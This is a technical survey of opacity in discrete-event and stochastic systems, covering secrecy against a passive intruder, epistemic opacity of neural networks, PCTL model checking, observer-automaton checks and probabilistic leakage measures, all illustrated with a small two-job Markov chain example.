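# Forms of opacity in stochastic systems and the logics used to verify them

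## Markov chains, observers and two meanings of opacity

A system is opaque to an observer or user who cannot work out something about what happens inside it. In computer security, opacity is a protection because it prevents a hostile observer who sees part of what a system does from inferring a secret. Philosophers of science usually treat opacity in computer simulation and machine learning as a defect, because people who cannot follow how a climate model or a neural network reaches its output struggle to judge whether to rely on it.

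Many of these systems are stochastic, meaning that chance partly determines what they do next. Computer scientists check claims about such systems using probabilistic model checking. They describe the system as a mathematical model, write the claim as a logical formula, and run an algorithm that determines whether the model satisfies the formula. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a claim that a message arrives within five milliseconds with probability at least 0.89. They date the first algorithms to the 1980s and the first industrial-strength tools to the 2000s.

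### Secrecy and epistemic opacity

*Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) surveys opacity as a security notion for systems that move from state to state as events occur. Opacity generally requires that an intruder can never be sure the system is, was or will be in a secret state, and its variants differ mainly in which moment the secret concerns. The intruder is passive and only watches and reasons. Mullins (2013) describes the intruder as knowing the system perfectly but observing its behaviour only partially. This pessimistic assumption is sensible for a designer, because a system that keeps its secret from an intruder who knows its whole design also keeps it from one who knows less.

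Paul Humphreys introduced the philosophical notion in 2004 in a discussion of computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the definition that later authors quote. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys had in mind the steps a computer takes between an abstract model and its output, which are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. He argues that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the model's equations.

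Humphreys says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process, and later papers define relevance in different ways. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain some other element or the system's output. *Grounds for trust* (2019) instead identifies the relevant elements with the steps of the argument that justifies the result, and analyses "does not know" in terms of access to those steps and the ability to survey them.

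Neural networks show that someone can have full access to a system without being able to survey it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that anyone with the file can inspect every weight in a network, even if there are billions, yet the network remains epistemically opaque. Even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns, a problem that *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls learning opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes opacity that depends on who is looking from opacity due to the sheer complexity of computation, which affects all users equally.

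In both secrecy and epistemic opacity, therefore, a person has limited access to a system and cannot infer something about it. The kind of limit differs, though. An intruder fully understands the model but sees only part of the run, while the user of a neural network may see every number without understanding what the numbers mean.

The two meanings also differ in how much must be unknown. Secrecy requires that the intruder never learn one designated fact, whatever the system shows, while epistemic opacity requires only that the user not know at least one relevant element. A published network may have no secrets and still be opaque to everyone who runs it. A ten-line password checker can be clear to the engineer who wrote it and still keep the password from everyone else.

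### A Markov chain with a secret job

A Markov chain is the simplest model of a system that runs on chance. At each time step the chain is in one state, and it moves to the next with probabilities that depend only on the present state, not on earlier states or the time. In Kwiatkowska and Parker's definition, a labelled Markov chain consists of a countable set S of states, an initial state, a transition matrix P and a labelling L. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, so each row sums to 1. The labelling gives the basic statements that are true in each state. A state in which the system has finished has a transition to itself with probability 1.

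In one example, a device starts a secret job with probability 0.3 and an ordinary job with probability 0.7. The two jobs look the same from outside while they run, and then the device shows a signal. After the secret job, the signal is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. After the ordinary job, it is *a* or *c*, each with probability 0.5.

| State | Next state | Labels | Visible from outside |
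|---|---|---|---|
| start | sec (0.3), ord (0.7) | none | idle |
| sec | sec-a (0.9), sec-b (0.1) | secret | busy |
| ord | ord-a (0.5), ord-c (0.5) | none | busy |
| sec-a | sec-a (1) | secret, a | a |
| sec-b | sec-b (1) | secret, b | b |
| ord-a | ord-a (1) | a | a |
| ord-c | ord-c (1) | c | c |

A Markov chain has no memory apart from its present state, so the state must record anything about the past that still matters. Here that is which job ran, so two different states show the signal a.

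A run is one sequence of states that the chain passes through. The probability of the beginning of a run is the product of the transition probabilities along it. For example, the device goes from start through sec to sec-a with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A single infinite run often has probability zero, so the theory assigns probabilities to sets of runs, starting with the set of all runs that share a given beginning. The device has only four runs, with probabilities 0.27 (secret job, a), 0.03 (secret job, b), 0.35 (ordinary job, a) and 0.35 (ordinary job, c).

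A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, a controller or an unknown environment picks one of the available actions, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy that specifies the action for every state reduces the process to an ordinary Markov chain.

Much of the analysis of Markov chains comes down to one quantity, the hitting probability. For a set B of states, the hitting probability h(s) is the probability that a run from s ever reaches B. It obeys a system of linear equations:

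h(s) = 1, if s is in B;

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · h(s′), summed over all states s′, if s is not in B.

The second line holds because a run that has not yet reached B must take a step, and its probability of reaching B is then that of the state it lands in. The equations can have more than one solution, so Termine, in *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics*, defines the hitting probability as the minimal non-negative solution.

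The device shows why the extra condition is necessary. Let B contain only sec-b. The equation for ord-c is then h(ord-c) = h(ord-c), which holds for any value. Setting h(ord-c) = 1 gives h(ord) = 0.5 and h(start) = 0.03 + 0.35 = 0.38, and this satisfies every equation, even though a device that has shown c never shows b afterwards. The minimal solution has h(ord-c) = 0, and gives h(sec) = 0.1, h(ord) = 0 and h(start) = 0.03.

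Termine also describes an iterative method for computing this solution. It starts with the value 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equations repeatedly until the values stop changing. After t rounds, the values are the probabilities of reaching B within t steps. On the device, the value of sec becomes 0.1 in the first round, the value of start becomes 0.03 in the second, and no value changes after that.

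### What the observer sees and what the observer knows

An observation function maps what the system does to what the observer sees. For the device, it replaces each state with the entry in the last column of the table, so the run through sec to sec-a and the run through ord to ord-a both become "idle, busy, a, a, …". *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) calls the set of all runs with the same observation an observation class. The observer cannot distinguish between runs in the same class.

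*Quantifying Opacity* (Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas, 2013) defines secrecy using two parameters, this function and the secret itself, which is a set of runs. The secret is opaque if no observation the system can produce has a class entirely inside the secret set. For the device, the secret set contains the two runs with the secret job. The class for signal a contains one of them and one ordinary run, so an observer who sees a can't tell whether the secret job ran. The class for b contains only the other secret run, so an observer who sees b is certain that the secret job ran, and the secret is not opaque.

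An observer who sees c also learns which job ran, but this does not violate the definition, because the secret is that the secret job ran. To protect the ordinary job too, a designer would have to declare a second secret, that the ordinary job ran, and check it as well, and that check would fail on c.

Logicians express the same idea with a knowledge operator, K. An agent knows a statement φ, written K φ, if φ is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The actual state is always among those states, so an agent can only know what is true. In Termine's version, each agent has a local state that holds all its information, and the agent cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if its local state is the same in both. For the observer of the device, K secret holds only in sec-b. It fails in sec-a because ord-a looks the same, and in sec because ord looks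 the same. In these terms, a secret is opaque if K secret never becomes true.

An observer who remembers all past observations can often rule out more possibilities than one who sees only the current display. Yin's intruder reasons from the whole sequence of observations, so to get the same result from an operator on states, the modeller has to build the observer's memory into the states. Memory makes no difference for this device, because the latest display already contains all the information in the history.

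The operator models an intruder much better than it models a puzzled user, because it treats agents as knowing every logical consequence of what they know, however much work it would take to derive. For an intruder, this is again a prudent worst-case assumption. But it gives the wrong answer for someone who can read all the weights of a neural network. This person can distinguish the network from every other, so they would count as knowing everything that follows from the weights, and the opacity that philosophers worry about would be ruled out by definition. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Termine proposes to count as explicit knowledge only what an agent can derive from the information it is aware of by making the best use of its finite resources, which is much closer to Humphreys's concern.

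### PCTL

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, or PCTL, is a language for statements about how probable it is that a run has some property over time. Hansson and Jonsson introduced it in 1994. It has formulas about states, written φ, and formulas about runs, written ψ:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈r[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any label, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", r is a number between 0 and 1, and ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. A run satisfies X φ if φ holds in its next state. It satisfies φ₁ U φ₂ (read "φ₁ until φ₂") if φ₂ holds in some state of the run and φ₁ holds in every earlier state. A state s satisfies P⋈r[ψ] if the probability that a run from s satisfies ψ stands in the relation ⋈ to r. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ. Many authors add a version of "until" with a deadline of t steps.

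PCTL is based on CTL, an older logic without probabilities that uses "on all runs" and "on some run" where PCTL uses its operator P. For "until", "with probability 1" is a weaker statement than "on all runs", as Kwiatkowska and Parker correctly note, although Termine presents the two as equivalent. Suppose a state moves to a goal with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3. A run from that state reaches the goal with probability 1, but not all runs reach it, because a run that stays put forever is possible even though its probability is zero. The difference matters for secrets, because a guarantee with probability 1 can still have exceptions.

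### Checking a formula

The model-checking algorithm takes a finite Markov chain and a formula and returns the set of states that satisfy the formula. It splits the formula into parts, down to single labels, and computes the satisfying states for each part, starting with the smallest. A label is true in the states that carry it. For "not", the algorithm takes the complement of a set, and for "and", the intersection of two sets. When it reaches an operator P, it already has the satisfying states for everything inside.

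For X φ it adds up, for each state, the probabilities of moving into a state that satisfies φ. "Until" takes more work. In the procedure that Kwiatkowska and Parker describe, the algorithm first looks for the states where φ₁ U φ₂ has probability exactly 0 and those where it has probability exactly 1. It can find both sets by searching along the possible transitions, without any arithmetic on probabilities, and so without rounding errors. For each remaining state s it sets up an equation like those for the hitting probability:

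x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all states s′.

Because the zeros are already in place, the system has a unique solution, and the minimality condition is no longer needed. Any standard method for linear equations will find this solution.

Take the formula P≥0.6[F a] on the device: with probability at least 0.6, the device eventually shows the signal that both jobs can produce. The innermost parts are "true", which holds everywhere, and a, which holds in sec-a and ord-a. Those two states have probability 1. From sec-b and ord-c the device can never get to a, so they have probability 0. Three equations are left:

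x(sec) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

x(ord) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

x(start) = 0.3 × x(sec) + 0.7 × x(ord) = 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62

The formula P≥0.6[F a] holds in start, sec, sec-a and ord-a. It fails in ord, where the probability is only 0.5, and in sec-b and ord-c. A larger formula containing P≥0.6[F a] could use the set of four states where it holds like any other label.

The device never returns to a state it has left, so these equations are easy to solve one after the other. In a chain with loops, an unknown can appear on both sides of an equation. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a six-state chain in which the state s₂ returns to itself with probability 0.1, moves to states of probability 1 with a total probability of 0.8, and otherwise moves to a state of probability 0. The equation is x₂ = 0.1 · x₂ + 0.8, so x₂ = 8/9. The initial state moves to s₂ with probability 0.9 and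 to a state of probability 0 with probability 0.1, so its own probability is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The initial state does not satisfy their formula, which requires a probability strictly above 0.8.

The formula P≥0.6[F a] does not refer to an observer. The value 0.62 describes only the device, and it took a comparison of runs by hand to show that a is the signal that protects the secret. However, the same bottom-up procedure can handle the knowledge operator. To find where K φ holds, the algorithm computes the set of states that satisfy φ, checks each class of states that the agent cannot tell apart, and keeps the classes that lie wholly inside the set. For K secret on the device, it would keep only the class that contains just sec-b.

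The time needed to check a PCTL formula on a given finite Markov chain grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states, though the number of states can be enormous. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) classes the problem of finding out whether a formula is true in at least one Markov chain, finite or infinite, as highly undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it for every formula.

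## What an observer must not be able to infer

In its yes-or-no form, opacity compares runs with each other. A secret is opaque if, for every secret run, some non-secret run looks the same to the intruder. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that no observation class lies entirely inside the secret set. Mu and Clark (2022), in *Quantitative Verification of Opacity Properties in Security Systems*, write it as an inclusion. If φ is the set of secret runs and obs is the observation function, then φ is opaque when

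obs(φ) ⊆ obs(not φ).

The inclusion fails for the device with two jobs because no ordinary run looks like the run that ends in b. The definition does not depend on probabilities, so the device would violate it even if b appeared only once in a million runs. Checking the inclusion requires comparing runs, so logicians state it in logics that can do this, such as HyperLTL.

### Origins and non-interference

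Mu and Clark credit Mazaré with introducing opacity. It was used early on to analyse security protocols, where the secret might be the value of a variable. *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets* (Bryans, Koutny and Ryan, 2005) extended it to systems in general, modelled as Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places. *Opacity generalised to transition systems* (Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and colleagues, 2008) extended it to transition systems, which consist only of states and labelled moves between them.

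Computer security already had a stricter notion, non-interference, usually attributed to Goguen and Meseguer. It forbids any flow of information from secret inputs to public outputs. Bryans and colleagues point out that this is a poor fit for elections, where observers may usually know that a person voted, but not how. Opacity can express this requirement because it protects one chosen item of information and permits other leaks.

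Schoepe and Sabelfeld's *Understanding and Enforcing Opacity* illustrates the difference between opacity and non-interference with a program that reports a user's location. A clinic occupies the rectangle with opposite corners at (200, 50) and (400, 150). When the user is outside the clinic, the program publishes the true location, and when the user is inside, it publishes (100, 200). The output depends on the secret location, so the program violates non-interference. But the statement "the user is in the clinic" is opaque, because a user who is actually at (100, 200), outside the clinic, would produce the same output.

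Schoepe and Sabelfeld also prove that a program satisfies non-interference if and only if every informative statement about its secret inputs is opaque. They call a statement informative if, for every choice of public inputs, some secret input makes it false. The clinic program does not satisfy non-interference, because an intruder who sees (5, 5) knows where the user is, and also knows that the user is not in the clinic.

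Symmetric opacity prevents an observer from inferring either that a secret statement is true or that it is false. Schoepe and Sabelfeld propose to achieve it by publishing a random location outside the clinic whenever the user is inside. Their printed program does not fully achieve this, because it draws the two coordinates separately and keeps each outside the clinic's range. It therefore never generates a point such as (300, 10), which lies outside the clinic but within its horizontal range. An intruder who sees that point knows that it is the user's true location.

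Any part of an opaque secret is also opaque, but combining two opaque secrets can produce one that is not. If both jobs of the device always ended in *a*, "the secret job ran" and "the ordinary job ran" would both be opaque, but "one of the two jobs ran" would not be, because the intruder would be certain of it.

### Secrets about the present, the past and the future

Most kinds of opacity define the secret as a set of states and differ in which moment's state they protect. The definitions in the table follow Yin, except the one for language-based opacity, where the secret is a set of event sequences.

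| Kind of opacity | What the intruder must never be sure of |
|---|---|
| Current-state | The system is in a secret state now |
| Initial-state | The system started in a secret state |
| Initial-and-final-state | The system's starting state and present state form a secret pair |
| K-step | The system is in a secret state now, or was in one at a given moment within the last K observations |
| Infinite-step | The system was in a secret state at a given moment, however long ago |
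| Pre-opacity | The system will enter a secret state, a certain number of steps before it does |
| Language-based | The events so far form a secret sequence |

If the device's only secret state is sec, in which the secret job is running, the device has current-state opacity but not one-step opacity. The display shows "busy" during both the secret job and the ordinary one, and the device has left sec by the time the signal b appears, so an intruder is never sure that the device is currently in sec. But an intruder who sees b knows that the device was in sec one step earlier.

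Bryans and colleagues use a tiny Petri net to show that an intruder may be able to infer a system's initial state but not its current one. The net is in effect a box that starts either full or empty, and the secret is that the box is full. A full box can stay full or become empty, and both moves produce the signal a. An empty box has no moves. An intruder who sees a therefore knows that the box started full but not whether it is still full, so the net has current-state opacity but lacks initial-state opacity. Another of their nets has initial-state opacity but lacks current-state opacity. Its only move puts a token into a hidden place, so an intruder who sees the move knows that the place is occupied now but not whether it was occupied at the start.

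Initial-state opacity suits secrets fixed before the system runs, such as cryptographic keys. *Verification and Synthesis of Opacity for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) applies it to a robot that must plan a path without revealing that it started from a secret location. The planning algorithm simultaneously tracks two paths that produce the same observation.

Initial-and-final-state opacity can hold even when the intruder knows where the system started. If a trip from home to a clinic looks the same as a trip from home to a shop, the intruder knows the traveller left home but can't be sure of the pair (home, clinic).

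*A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (2021) distinguishes two versions of K-step opacity. Separate opacity requires that the intruder cannot identify a step at which the system was in a secret state, while joint opacity requires that the intruder cannot tell that it visited one at all. Suppose one run visits a secret state only at its first step, another does so only at its second, and the two look the same to the intruder. Separate opacity holds because the intruder can't be sure that the system was in a secret state at either particular step. But if no other run looks like these two, the intruder knows that the system visited a secret state at one of the two steps, so joint opacity fails.

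The separate version is the usual one. Its infinite-step form, analysed in *Verification of infinite-step opacity and complexity considerations* (2012), requires the intruder to remain uncertain for as long as the system operates. *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) cites Yin and Lafortune's result that a system with n states is infinite-step opaque if and only if it is (2ⁿ − 2)-step opaque. For the device, which has seven states, it is therefore enough to verify 126-step opacity.

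Pre-opacity requires that an intruder can't predict a visit to a secret state. If the device's only secret state is sec-b, the device meets this requirement, because after showing "busy" it may still show a or c instead of b. It lacks current-state opacity, however, because the intruder knows the device is in sec-b when b appears.

### Translating one kind into another

Many of these differences disappear once the states contain enough information. A modeller can turn initial-state opacity into current-state opacity by copying the starting state into every later state. The same change works for initial-and-final-state opacity, because each state then includes both the starting and present states. For pre-opacity, Yin describes a procedure that first works out what must happen from each state and then treats the problem as one about the current state.

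Cassez, Dubreil and Marchand (2012), in *Synthesis of opaque systems with static and dynamic masks*, translate language-based opacity into current-state opacity. Their first example is almost the same as the earlier device. The hidden event h is the secret, another hidden event p is harmless, and the possible sequences are h then a, p then a, and h then b. They run a finite automaton that recognises the secret sequences alongside the system, so that the combined state records whether the events so far form a secret sequence. The translation takes polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic, meaning each event leads to at most one next state. Otherwise they first have to make it deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially. The method also requires the secret to be regular, meaning some finite automaton recognises it.

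Balun and Masopust show how to turn current-state opacity into K-step opacity for any K. They add one visible event and two new states, one secret and one non-secret. The event leads from every original secret state to the new secret state, and from every original non-secret state to the new non-secret state. The system stops there, so the intruder makes no later observations and the value of K doesn't matter.

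The reverse translation, from K-step to current-state opacity, was harder. *Transforming opacity verification to nonblocking verification in modular systems* (2019) still treated it as impossible for verification. Balun and Masopust then found a translation, but it became impractical for large K. Their improved version is polynomial in the number of digits needed to write K. Current-state, K-step and infinite-step opacity can therefore be translated into one another with a moderate amount of computation, and results about how hard it is to check one carry over to the others.

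### Building the observer automaton

An algorithm checks current-state opacity by computing the intruder's current-state estimate after every possible observation. This estimate is the set of states the system may be in, given what the intruder has seen. The observer automaton has one state for each estimate and one transition for each new observation. It depends only on which transitions are possible in the original chain, not on their probabilities.

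For the device, the algorithm begins with the display "idle", which only start shows, so the first estimate is {start}. The successors of start are sec and ord, which both show "busy", so the next estimate is {sec, ord}. The successors of these two states are sec-a, sec-b, ord-a and ord-c, which the algorithm groups by what they show. Each group leads only back to itself, so the construction ends with five estimates.

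| Display so far | Estimate | Only secret states? |
|---|---|---|
| idle | {start} | no |
| idle, busy | {sec, ord} | no |
| idle, busy, a | {sec-a, ord-a} | no |
| idle, busy, b | {sec-b} | yes |
| idle, busy, c | {ord-c} | no |

The secret states here are sec, sec-a and sec-b, so the intruder must never learn that the secret job is running or has run. The device is current-state opaque if no estimate consists only of secret states. The estimate {sec-b} contains only a secret state, so observing b reveals the secret and the device is not current-state opaque.

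The device becomes opaque if the designer removes the transition from sec to sec-b, because the secret job then always ends in a and the estimate {sec-b} disappears. The designer could instead keep the transition and make sec-b display a. The estimate after a would then be {sec-a, sec-b, ord-a}, which contains an ordinary state.

The observer automaton is small here, but a system with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, and some systems need almost as many estimates. Take a system with states 0 to 20 that emits a or b at every step. In state 0 it can stay there on either signal, and when it emits a it can also move to state 1. From states 1 to 19 it moves to the next state on either signal. The estimate then contains state 1 if the last signal was a, state 2 if the signal before that was a, and so on up to state 20. Each sequence of the last 20 signals gives a different estimate, so this 21-state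 system has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 estimates.

### How hard the check is

Cassez and colleagues prove that checking opacity for a finite automaton with a fixed set of visible events is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

The check needs only modest memory because an algorithm can guess a revealing observation one signal at a time and keep only the present estimate, without storing the whole observer automaton. It can still take a long time. Bryans and colleagues reduce the check to comparing two automata, one that accepts the observations of secret runs and one that accepts those of non-secret runs. The algorithm must show that the second automaton accepts every observation the first accepts. This is a standard PSPACE-complete problem for automata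 that can move to several states on the same signal.

Balun and Masopust show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even for systems with one secret state and two visible events. It is harder still for systems made of many interacting parts. Yin describes the general problem for these systems as EXPSPACE-hard, so even the memory needed may grow exponentially. Mullins reports that no algorithm can decide opacity in every case if the secret and the observation function can be arbitrary, even for finite systems. These are worst-case results, and Yin notes that researchers know much less about how difficult typical applications are.

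### Checking secrets about the past

Verifying K-step and infinite-step opacity requires more than the intruder's current estimate, because later observations can change what the intruder believes about an earlier moment. Yin and Lafortune's two-way observer therefore uses observations from both before and after that moment. *Verification of infinite-step and K-step opacity Using Petri Nets* (2019) describes it as combining the observer automaton of the system with that of the reversed system, in which every transition runs backwards.

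Each state of the two-way observer is a pair of sets. One set contains the states compatible with what the intruder saw up to the chosen moment, and the other contains the states from which the later observations could follow. Their intersection is the delayed estimate, the set of states that the system may have been in at that moment. The system is infinite-step opaque if every intersection is empty or contains a non-secret state. An empty intersection doesn't violate opacity because no run produces the first half of the observation followed by the second.

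In the device example with sec as the only secret state, the forward set is {sec, ord} when the display shows "busy". If the next signal is b, the backward set is {sec, sec-b}, because these are the only states that b can follow. The intersection is {sec}, so the intruder learns that the secret job was running. If the next signal is a, the backward set is {sec, ord, sec-a, ord-a}, the intersection is {sec, ord}, and the intruder remains uncertain. For K-step opacity, the algorithm explores the backward part for only K observations.

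Each set can be any of 2ⁿ subsets, so there can be up to 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ pairs. *Opacity of nondeterministic transition systems* (2018) accordingly gives a complexity proportional to 4ⁿ for infinite-step opacity and 2ⁿ for current-state and initial-state opacity.

Balun and Masopust found a method that needs less computation and does not run the system backwards. Whenever an estimate contains a secret state, their algorithm pairs that state with the set of non-secret states in the same estimate. It then follows both forward under the same observations for up to K steps. If the set becomes empty while the secret state still has a continuation, only a secret run could have produced what the intruder has seen.

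In the device, the starting pair is (sec, {ord}). Signal a leads to (sec-a, {ord-a}), which is harmless. Signal b leads to (sec-b, ∅), which shows that the device is not one-step opaque. A system with n states has at most n · 2ⁿ pairs. For 20 states, that is about 21 million, compared with about 1.1 trillion for the two-way observer. The running time is proportional to (n + m) · 2ⁿ, where m is the number of transitions left after the algorithm removes invisible events, and does not depend on K.

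### What the intruder can see

All these verdicts depend on the observation function. In the simplest version, fixed observation, each event is always visible or always invisible, and the intruder sees the sequence with the invisible events erased. If a designer makes more events invisible, an opaque set of secret runs remains opaque, since runs that looked alike before still do. Balun and Masopust give a small system with events a, b and c in which an intruder who sees ab learns that the system was in a secret state. Making c invisible makes the system one-step opaque, because a non-secret run that includes c now looks like ab too.

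Erasing an event is different from replacing it with silence. Suppose sec-b keeps showing "busy" instead of b. An intruder who reads the display at every step sees "idle, busy, busy", which no other run produces, so the silence reveals the secret. An intruder without a clock sees only the changes in the display and can't tell sec-b from a job that is still running. Schoepe and Sabelfeld discuss a similar case, Flickr's option to suppress the location of photographs taken in a sensitive area. The option keeps the area secret only from someone who doesn't notice the missing location.

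With dynamic observation, whether an event is visible depends on what has happened so far. If the device also shows b in a harmless self-test before it starts a job, a fixed mask would have to hide every b to protect the secret. The dynamic masks of Cassez and colleagues could hide just the b that follows the secret job.

Under Orwellian observation, what an observer learns about an event can also depend on later events. *Enforcing opacity with Orwellian observation* studies a version in which a hidden event remains hidden unless a later "downgrading" event reveals it. If the device keeps b in a private log, the secret is opaque unless someone can release the log after a secret run. Checking whether a regular secret is opaque under this kind of projection is PSPACE-complete, but the problem is undecidable for general Orwellian observation functions.

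Delayed observation occurs in networks, where signals may arrive late or out of order. Suppose a secret job sends signal a before signal c, and an ordinary job sends c before a. An intruder who receives the signals in the order they were sent can tell the jobs apart. But if the network can swap the signals, the intruder may receive either order from either job, so the secret is opaque.

Several observers who cooperate can learn what none of them could learn alone. Suppose a secret job turns on both a lamp and a fan, while one ordinary job turns on only the lamp and another only the fan. An observer who sees only the lamp can't be certain that the secret job ran, and neither can one who sees only the fan, but they can be certain if they tell each other what they saw. If they can tell each other only whether they are certain that the secret job ran, neither will ever report certainty, and together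 they can't distinguish the secret job from the ordinary ones. Yin uses the term joint opacity for notions that account for such cooperation.

A designer whose system fails the check can change either the system or what the intruder sees. A supervisor can disable events that would lead to a revealing run, a mask can hide events, and an edit function can insert fictitious ones. Cassez and colleagues compute all the dynamic masks that keep a given secret opaque, which takes exponential time in the worst case. If the intruder knows how the supervisor works, a non-secret run protects the secret only if that run is still possible under supervision.

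## Measuring how much a random system reveals

The opacity check depends only on which runs are possible, so its verdict can mislead when some runs are far more probable than others. The device with two jobs fails the check because signal b reveals the secret job, yet b appears in only 3% of runs. Signal a causes no violation, but it raises the probability of the secret job from 0.30 to 0.27/0.62, or about 0.44.

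A device can also pass the check while hiding almost nothing. Suppose the secret job always shows a, while the ordinary job shows a with probability 0.001 and c otherwise. Every secret run has an ordinary run that looks the same, so the secret is opaque in the strict sense. But the device runs the secret job and shows a with probability 0.3, and it runs the ordinary job and shows a with probability 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007. An observer who sees a can therefore be about 99.8% sure (0.3/0.3007) that the secret job ran. The original device hides its secret much better but fails the check.

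### The probability of a revealing run

The simplest measure adds up the probabilities of all observations that make the observer certain. If P(o) is the probability that the system produces observation o, the disclosure is

D = Σ P(o), summed over every o whose observation class lies inside the secret set.

D is 0.03 for the original device and 0 for the modified one. Bérard and colleagues call this measure liberal probabilistic opacity, and use it to compare two systems that have the same possible runs. An observer can tell that a hidden action took place in a quarter of the runs of one system and three quarters of the runs of the other, a difference that the opacity check can't detect.

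Yin describes how to compute such a probability by combining the observer automaton with probabilistic model checking. Each state of the combined system pairs the actual state with the intruder's estimate, and the pairs again form a Markov chain. D is the probability of reaching a pair whose estimate contains only secret states. On the original device, the only reachable pair of this kind is (sec-b, {sec-b}), and solving the hitting probability equations gives the same 0.03.

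A designer who can tolerate small leaks may require only that the probability of a violation stay below a threshold θ. Saboori and Hadjicostis applied this idea to current-state opacity. Yin, Li and colleagues extended it to secrets about the past in *Infinite-Step Opacity of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems* (2017). A system meets their "almost infinite-step opacity" if the event sequences that violate infinite-step opacity for the first time have a total probability below θ. The total excludes later violations because every continuation of a revealing sequence is also revealing, so including them would count the same probability twice.

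In one example, the system may be in any of three states after signal a. If c follows, the intruder can rule out one, and a second c leaves only the secret state. The sequence that reveals it has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009, so the system fails infinite-step opacity but satisfies almost infinite-step opacity for any θ above 0.0009.

To check this property, an algorithm has to track, for every earlier moment, the possible pairs of the system's state then and its state now. The number of earlier moments grows without limit, but there are only finitely many different sets of such pairs, so the automaton that Yin and colleagues build is finite. For a system with n states, their construction allows up to n · 2ⁿ · 2^(2^(n²)) states, which is 524,288 for n = 2, although most of these combinations never occur.

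A step-based version of the requirement applies the threshold to each moment separately, so it can miss a leak that builds up. Suppose the original device returns to start after each signal and runs another job. Each job shows b with probability 0.03, so the device satisfies a step-based threshold of 0.05 at every moment. But the probability of at least one b in n jobs is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes one half at the 23rd job and approaches 1 as n grows, so the cumulative requirement fails for every θ below 1. The step-based version suits a secret that soon goes out of date, such as a patrol's current position, and the cumulative version suits a secret whose exposure does lasting damage.

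### Bounding the observer's belief

D is zero for the modified device because it counts only certainty. To register weaker evidence, a measure has to use the observer's posterior belief, which is the probability of the secret given the observation:

P(secret | o) = P(secret and o) / P(o).

The strictest requirement of this kind is that the belief stay below a threshold after every possible observation. With a threshold of 0.9, both devices fail, because the belief reaches 1 after b in the original device and 0.998 after a in the modified one.

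This requirement applies however rarely an observation occurs, so it suits secrets that must never become known, such as the identity of an informant. It also does not adjust for what the observer believed at the start. If the secret job ran 95% of the time, the device would fail at a threshold of 0.9 even with a blank display. A designer can instead limit how much the belief rises. For signal a on the original device, the rise is about 0.14.

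### Liberal and restrictive measures

Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas measure the strength of the remaining protection by averaging over all observations. Their restrictive probabilistic opacity, or RPO, is defined by

1/RPO = Σ P(o) / P(not secret | o), summed over all observations o.

RPO is a weighted harmonic mean of the probability that the secret is false. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to small values, so the observations that leave the least doubt that the secret is true affect RPO most. If any observation reveals the secret with certainty, its term is infinite and RPO is 0. RPO is 1 only if no run is secret.

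The original device has an RPO of 0 because of signal b. For the modified device, signal a contributes 0.3007 × 0.3007/0.0007, or about 129.2, and signal c contributes 0.6993. The RPO is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/129.9, or about 0.008.

Both measures also have versions for symmetric opacity. The liberal symmetric version adds the probabilities of the observations that rule the secret out. For the original device this gives 0.03 + 0.35 = 0.38, because c shows that the ordinary job ran. The restrictive symmetric version, RPSO, is

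RPSO = 1 / Σ P(o) · log₂(1/m(o)),

where m(o) is the smaller of P(secret | o) and P(not secret | o). This is the probability that the observer's best guess is wrong. RPSO is 1 if every observation leaves even odds, and 0 if any observation settles the question either way.

The last column of the table describes a third device, in which the ordinary job shows b instead of c, so both signals are ambiguous. The belief in the secret is about 0.44 after a and 0.08 after b.

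| Measure | Original device | Modified device | b in place of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Liberal symmetric | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Restrictive (RPO) | 0 | 0.008 | 0.66 |
| Restrictive symmetric (RPSO) | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Highest belief in the secret | 1 | 0.998 | 0.44 |

The best value is 0 for a liberal measure and 1 for a restrictive one. A restrictive measure is 0 if the system has even one perfect leak, however rare, so it can't rank systems that fail the opacity check. Liberal measures can't rank systems that pass it, so a designer needs a liberal measure for a leaky system and a restrictive one for an opaque system.

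Bérard and colleagues apply RPO to a shop's card terminal that contacts the customer's bank with a probability that depends on the price. The observer can tell only whether the terminal contacted the bank, perhaps from the delay, and wants to know whether the purchase was above €500. For the probabilities they assume, RPO is about 0.718.

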